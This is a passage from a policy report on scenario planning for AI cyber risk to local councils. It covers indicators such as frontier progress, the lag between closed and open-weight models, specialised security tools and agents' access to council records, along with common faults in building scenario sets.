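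| Variable | Indicator | Reading that changes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier progress | Points gained per year on a cyber index | Above about 19, starting early fails if the lag is 3 months |
| Capability lag | Months between closed and open-weight models on cyber tests | Below 12, waiting for the test fails |
| Specialised tools | Best security tool and best general model on the same tasks | Any tool in front |
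| Reach | Share of councils whose AI agents can read email and records | A level the team sets in advance |

The first threshold comes from the 3-month lag, which means that starting early requires at least nine months' warning. At 18.7 points a year, the frontier gains 14 points in nine months. Epoch AI measured a gain of about 18 points a year in general capability in early 2026, so on this borrowed scale starting early would have had almost no margin.

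The lag indicator has already crossed its threshold, since AISI and Epoch AI both put the lag in cybersecurity at seven months or less. On current evidence, waiting for the test is the wrong plan. But a large jump at the frontier can lengthen the lag for a while, so the team should keep checking the indicator.

### How a scenario set goes wrong

Too many variables make a set unmanageable. CFG started with 25 candidate variables and cut them to nine. If each were a yes/no question, the original 25 would have produced more than 33 million combinations. Two signs of this problem are that experts can't explain why they chose one combination over its neighbour, or that an added level never changes a result. For example, adding a 6-month lag would raise the council example from 24 combinations to 36, but both triggered plans would succeed and fail in the same cases as with a 3-month lag. Ritchey's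 rule is to merge levels that always receive the same ratings.

Double counting happens when two variables measure much the same thing. Capability and adoption are the most likely pair, because people expect better AI to attract more users. A team can spot the problem when the two rise and fall together in every scenario, which happens if its consistency checks rule out both slow progress with wide reach and take-off with limited reach. CFG avoided double counting by treating the number of AI users as a result of its other variables, but this leaves no way to compare two futures with equally capable AI and different levels of use. The council team kept reach as a variable by defining it as the access that councils give to agents, which depends on budgets and rules as well as on how good the agents are.

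Specialised systems can appear in every narrative without affecting the results. To check, the team can switch them from behind to ahead in each scenario and repeat the stress test. In Long Gap, the plan that waits for the test goes from having six months to spare to being at least 12 months short. If no result had changed under any plan, the team should have dropped the variable or asked whether its definition was poor. The team can check reach the same way, by adding or removing the limits on agents.

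The last fault is including an indicator that nobody collects data for. The team can find it by adding two columns to its list, one for the organisation that supplies each figure and one for the date of the latest figure. The only numerical measures CFG attached to its scenarios were the size of the largest training run and a score for automating AI research. A council could not use either to learn how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In the council example, two organisations supply figures for that lag, but there is no obvious source for specialised tools. Semgrep publishes useful comparisons of security tools and models, but it sells such tools and chooses when to publish, so the government would have to commission a regular test.

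There is no obvious source of data on reach either. The government could ask councils whether their AI agents can read email and residents' records, which would cost little and give the team its first data.
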